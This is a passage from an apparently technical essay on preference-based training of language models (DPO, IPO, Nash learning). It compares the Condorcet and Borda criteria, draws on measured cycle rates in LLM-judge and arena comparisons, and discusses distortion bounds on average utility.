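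Of the 7,497 matrices, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 contained a cycle. The researchers dropped the remaining 2,455. Some of these have a clear majority order that is not strongly transitive, like that of the five annotators, and in such matrices sampling can move a Condorcet winner out of first place. Strongly transitive matrices keep the same order under every sampler. The experiment could therefore show oscillation and concentration, but it did not test how often the wrong answer ranks first.

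They ran IPO for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, with a uniform reference and a uniform start, and varied α and the product βλ. On the cyclic matrices, each answer's probability varied more over time as either setting increased. In one example, the policy settled when both were small and kept oscillating when α was 0.9 and βλ was 0.4, or when α was 0.45 and βλ was 8. The amount of oscillation differed widely between matrices, as one would expect if it depends on the size of the majorities in each cycle.

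Raising either setting drove the final entropy close to zero on the strongly transitive matrices. In the worked example, the model gave only the best answer at α = 0.95.

They then repeated the worked examples with noisy preferences, estimating each share from five simulated votes and running 50 versions of each matrix. Oscillation and concentration persisted. At strong settings, however, two estimates of the same matrix could oscillate with different timing or concentrate at different speeds, so the average over the 50 versions was smoother than any single run.

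The DPO runs showed the same two patterns, but α mattered less. On the cyclic matrices, α made little difference to the size of the swings, which depended mainly on β and λ. On the strongly transitive matrices, β had the largest effect on concentration.

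## How often does this matter in practice, and should the Condorcet winner be on top?

Preference training can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first only if there is one and another answer has a higher weighted win rate. How often both conditions hold depends on people's preferences.

### Random rankings as a baseline

Suppose each annotator ranks three answers at random, with all six rankings equally likely. With three annotators, there are 6³ = 216 combinations. A Condorcet winner is missing only when the three rankings form a cycle. There are two such cycles, one in each direction, and 3! ways to assign the rankings to people, so this happens in 12 combinations. Counting the 7,776 combinations for five annotators in the same way gives the second row of the table. The last two columns cover only groups that have a Condorcet winner and assume uniform sampling.

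| Annotators | No Condorcet winner | Winner ties for top rank | Another answer ranks top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 0.8% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 0% | 9.9% |

The 0.8 percent in the second row is 60 combinations, all of which are the running example with the colours renamed. No other set of five complete rankings puts a different answer strictly above the Condorcet winner.

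In a very large group, the majority margins behave like normal variables. Red's margins over Green and over Blue have a correlation of 1/3, because two-thirds of the rankings put Red on the same side of both. Red therefore beats both with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) = 0.304, and some answer beats both others with probability 0.912. For a rival a to outrank the winner c, its margin over the third answer must exceed c's margin over that answer plus twice c's margin over a. The chance that three such normal variables are all positive is

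1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃)/(4π).

Here the correlations are 0.33, −0.94 and −0.47, so the chance is 0.015 for each of the six choices of c and a. Together, the six choices account for 9.0 percent of all groups, or 9.9 percent of the groups with a Condorcet winner.

Random rankings are not the worst case. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found the lowest possible probability of a winner when 2k − 1 people draw their rankings independently from the same distribution over n options:

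n^−(2k−2) · Σ_{ℓ=0}^{k−1} (2k−1 choose ℓ)(n − 1)^ℓ.

With five annotators, the minimum probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 51/81, or 63 percent, for three answers and under 9 percent for ten. The minimum occurs when the only possible rankings of the n answers are the n rotations of a single order, all equally likely.

Under random rankings, a Condorcet winner also becomes less likely as the number of options, n, grows. With three people, Sauermann's formula puts the probability at about 2.78/√n, which is 28 percent for 100 options and 9 percent for 1,000. Liu and colleagues extend the result to answers of unequal quality. In their model, each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the answers from the top down, choosing each one with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability that m annotators have a Condorcet winner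 falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), which is n^(−1/2) for three annotators and n^(−2/3) for five. The probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

This result describes a small panel, which can be quite different from the population behind it. An annotator who ranks this way has Bradley–Terry preferences, putting answer i above answer j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), where w is the weight. The answer with the highest weight is therefore the population's Condorcet winner, and DPO and IPO would rank it top under any independent sampler if they had the population's shares. The panel has too few votes to reveal it. Because the weights are bounded, no answer can stand out as the list grows, whereas a real sample may contain a few good answers and many poor ones. Sauermann likewise expects winners to be much more common in practice than under random rankings,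 because some options are better than others.

### Cycles in real comparisons

Most of the measurements concern AI judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested four sets of three models on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were cyclic on 4 to 8.5 percent of the instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were cyclic on 21 to 23 percent, nearly the 25 percent expected from coin flips, which produce a cycle in 2 of the 8 possible outcomes.

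Cycle rates vary among later judges. On long-form answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgments, 12.2 percent of Llama-4's and 15.3 percent of Gemini-2.5's. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found a rate of 10.8 percent for Llama 3 8B. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that GPT-4o was more consistent than a small Llama model. In the same tests, asking judges to reason before answering made them more accurate but less consistent.

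Cycles can arise without careless judging. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that one model may draw on several orderings, each internally consistent, across repeated queries. Pooling its answers can then produce a cycle, just as pooling answers from three consistent annotators can.

Cycles mostly disappear when whole models are compared over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and showed each pair of answers in both orders. A few appeared when they used a single verdict per pair, with the answers in random order. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks eight models by their results in the social deduction game Werewolf, found no cycles in 31,472 games. Samples of 1,000 games contained two cycles on average, so at least some apparent cycles come from too little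 data.

Human votes on whole models give a similar result. LMArena is a public site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that the maximal lottery on LMArena's pooled votes gives all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means no other model beat it by majority, although their method treats a pair with no votes as a tie. The winner may depend on who votes. For the five pairs of models that divided language groups most, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about the better model 42 to 47 percent of the time.

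In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), by contrast, 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test had at least one cycle among models. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the search covered every set of three from six metrics. A cycle among some models also doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner.

None of these works measures how often human preferences over the answers to one prompt have a Condorcet winner. That would require several people to judge every pair among three or more answers. The HelpSteer counts don't measure this either, because they come from constructed matrices.

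### How often the two criteria disagree

The closest measurement comes from search engines. Zoghi and colleagues took 136 simple ways of ranking web pages, used a model of users' clicks to simulate 400,000 comparisons for each pair, and drew thousands of random subsets. The Borda winner was also a Copeland winner, meaning an option that wins the most pairwise majority contests, in 51 percent of the subsets. The maximal lottery gave it a positive probability in 78 percent.

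These figures include matrices without a Condorcet winner, but they still limit how often the two criteria can disagree. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is both the only Copeland winner and the only option in the lottery, so the two overlaps must agree. The 26-point difference between them must come from matrices with no Condorcet winner, so these make up at least 26 percent of the total. For the same reason, the Borda winner missed an existing Condorcet winner in at most 22 percent of the matrices. Both rates depend on the click model. The full set of 136 had a Condorcet winner under two other standard models of user behaviour, but not under this one.

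There is less evidence from language models. In *Game Arena*, the Copeland ranking of the eight models matched their Elo ranking, which comes from a Bradley–Terry-style fit. But eight models with a clear order are an easy case, and none of the works above reports how often the criteria disagree about answers to a single prompt.

### Majority support or broad support

The argument for putting Blue first is that if the model gives any other answer, a majority would want to replace it with Blue. Finding more answers that everyone dislikes, or sampling Green more often, doesn't weaken this argument.

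The argument for Red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank Blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable options, which often means a compromise that no group strongly opposes. They also report the standard criticism that the rule can prefer a bland answer to a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

Borda's rule also takes account of strength of preference, but only indirectly. The two annotators who prefer Red rank it two places above Blue, and the three who prefer Blue rank it one place above Red, so Red leads by 4 places to 3. But the extra place comes from Green being ranked between Red and Blue, and the rankings don't show whether that reflects a strong preference. In this invented example, the numbers are how much each annotator values each colour.

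| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: two annotators | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Case 1: three annotators | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Case 1: average** | **0.94** | **0.20** | **0.60** |
| Case 2: two annotators | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: three annotators | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Case 2: average** | **0.46** | **0.38** | **0.96** |

Both cases produce the original five rankings, so they give the same preference matrix if people always choose the answer they value more. Red is better on average in case 1 and Blue is better on average in case 2, so no rule that uses only the preference matrix can choose correctly in both.

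### What a rule can lose in average utility

A person's utility for an outcome is the value they place on it. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. If people always choose the answer they value more, distortion is infinite for Borda and for every Condorcet-consistent rule. This is because choosing Blue loses almost all the achievable utility if the three of the five annotators who put Blue first barely care and the other two care a great deal about Red. If instead the three care a great deal and the other two barely care, choosing Red is just as bad.

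Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite results by assuming that people sometimes choose the answer they value less, and do so less often when the difference is large. Each user has utilities u between 0 and 1 and prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(η(u_i − u_j)). The number η measures how sharply people choose and is unrelated to β. Gölz and colleagues show that the average utilities U then satisfy

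P_ij − 1/2 ≤ η(U_i/4 − ℓU_j), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

The two constants are slopes. Between 0 and 1, the curve σ(ηd) − 1/2 lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope ηℓ.

If i is a Condorcet winner, the left side is at least zero for every j. So no answer's average utility can exceed U_i by more than a factor of

D = 1/(4ℓ) = (η/2)(1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η).

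The maximal lottery has the same guarantee when there is no Condorcet winner, because it doesn't lose on average to any answer. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee less than D for every population and number of answers if each user supplies one comparison. They prove an upper bound of D² for the Borda winner, the answer that DPO and reward models lead to when the penalty for leaving the reference policy vanishes. The proof uses the inequality twice, because it compares both the Borda winner and the best answer with the average sampled answer.

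| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Condorcet winner or maximal lottery (D) | Upper bound for Borda (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case is between the values in the two columns. For large η, it is at least about η, which is twice D. On this measure, the Condorcet winner has the better guarantee, but the Borda winner can still have higher average utility in a particular group, as in case 1.

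The difference grows when the policy has to stay close to the reference. Nash learning keeps the guarantee D for any sampler, measured against the best policy within the same KL divergence. DPO and reward models can lose a factor that grows exponentially with η, and that factor has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

The proof uses a heavily sampled third answer, like Green in the colour example. Set η = 10 and suppose that nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 3 people in 10,000 value only b, at 1. If the sampler draws c 10,000 times as often as a or b, the weighted win rates of a and b depend mostly on how they do against c, and the small minority gives b the higher rate. If the reference policy almost never gives c, a policy that stays close to it must choose mainly between a and b, and DPO chooses b. But 73 percent of people prefer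 a to b, and a's average utility is over 300 times b's. Such extreme sampling is unlikely, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when the sampler is the reference policy.

Average utility is also not the only reasonable standard. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population indifferent between two answers from one evenly split with strong feelings on both sides. Research they survey shows that two comparisons per annotator can distinguish them under mild conditions, so engineers could learn how strong preferences are without inferring this from ranking positions.

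The dispute would matter less if the model didn't have to treat everyone alike. Giving Red to the two annotators who like it and Blue to the other three would give everybody their first choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that does this for groups the system can identify, which may overlap. The method approaches the bound D within every group as comparisons accumulate. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method can't help where a user's group is unknown or doesn't predict their preferences.

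### When the sampler decides

Failing to rank the Condorcet winner first is a fault only for someone who accepts the Condorcet criterion. But letting the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of sampler should also trouble someone who prefers Borda. For the five annotators, uniform sampling puts Red first, as Borda does. The skewed sampler puts Blue, the Condorcet winner, first, but only by luck.

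The random-ranking baseline gives a rough idea of how often the sampler matters. Take a very large group and three answers, and compare uniform sampling with a sampler that almost always draws one particular answer. The sampled answer ranks top both times with probability (0.912 − 0.090)/3 = 0.274. For each of the other two, four inequalities between normal margins must hold, and the solid angle they enclose gives a probability of

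(arcsin 0.577 + arcsin 0.816 + arcsin 0.5 + arcsin 0.943)/(4π) = 0.265.

The top answer therefore differs between the two samplers in about 20 percent of groups. By the same method, a Condorcet winner fails to rank top in 11.9 percent of cases under the concentrated sampler and 9.9 percent under the uniform one. So in this baseline the sampler has little effect on how often the Condorcet winner loses, but a considerable effect on which answer wins. Real preferences are probably less evenly balanced, which should make both kinds of change rarer.

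Model evaluation has had the same problem. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against a single baseline, which is equivalent to sampling only one opponent. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changed the ranking. When they compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. This improvement came from balancing the opponents and did not require a Condorcet rule.

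For training, majority labels and Nash learning without a penalty would satisfy someone who wants the Condorcet winner on top. They would not satisfy someone who favors Borda, who wants the size of each majority to count. That person would need to choose the comparison distribution deliberately, state it, and reweight the collected pairs to match.
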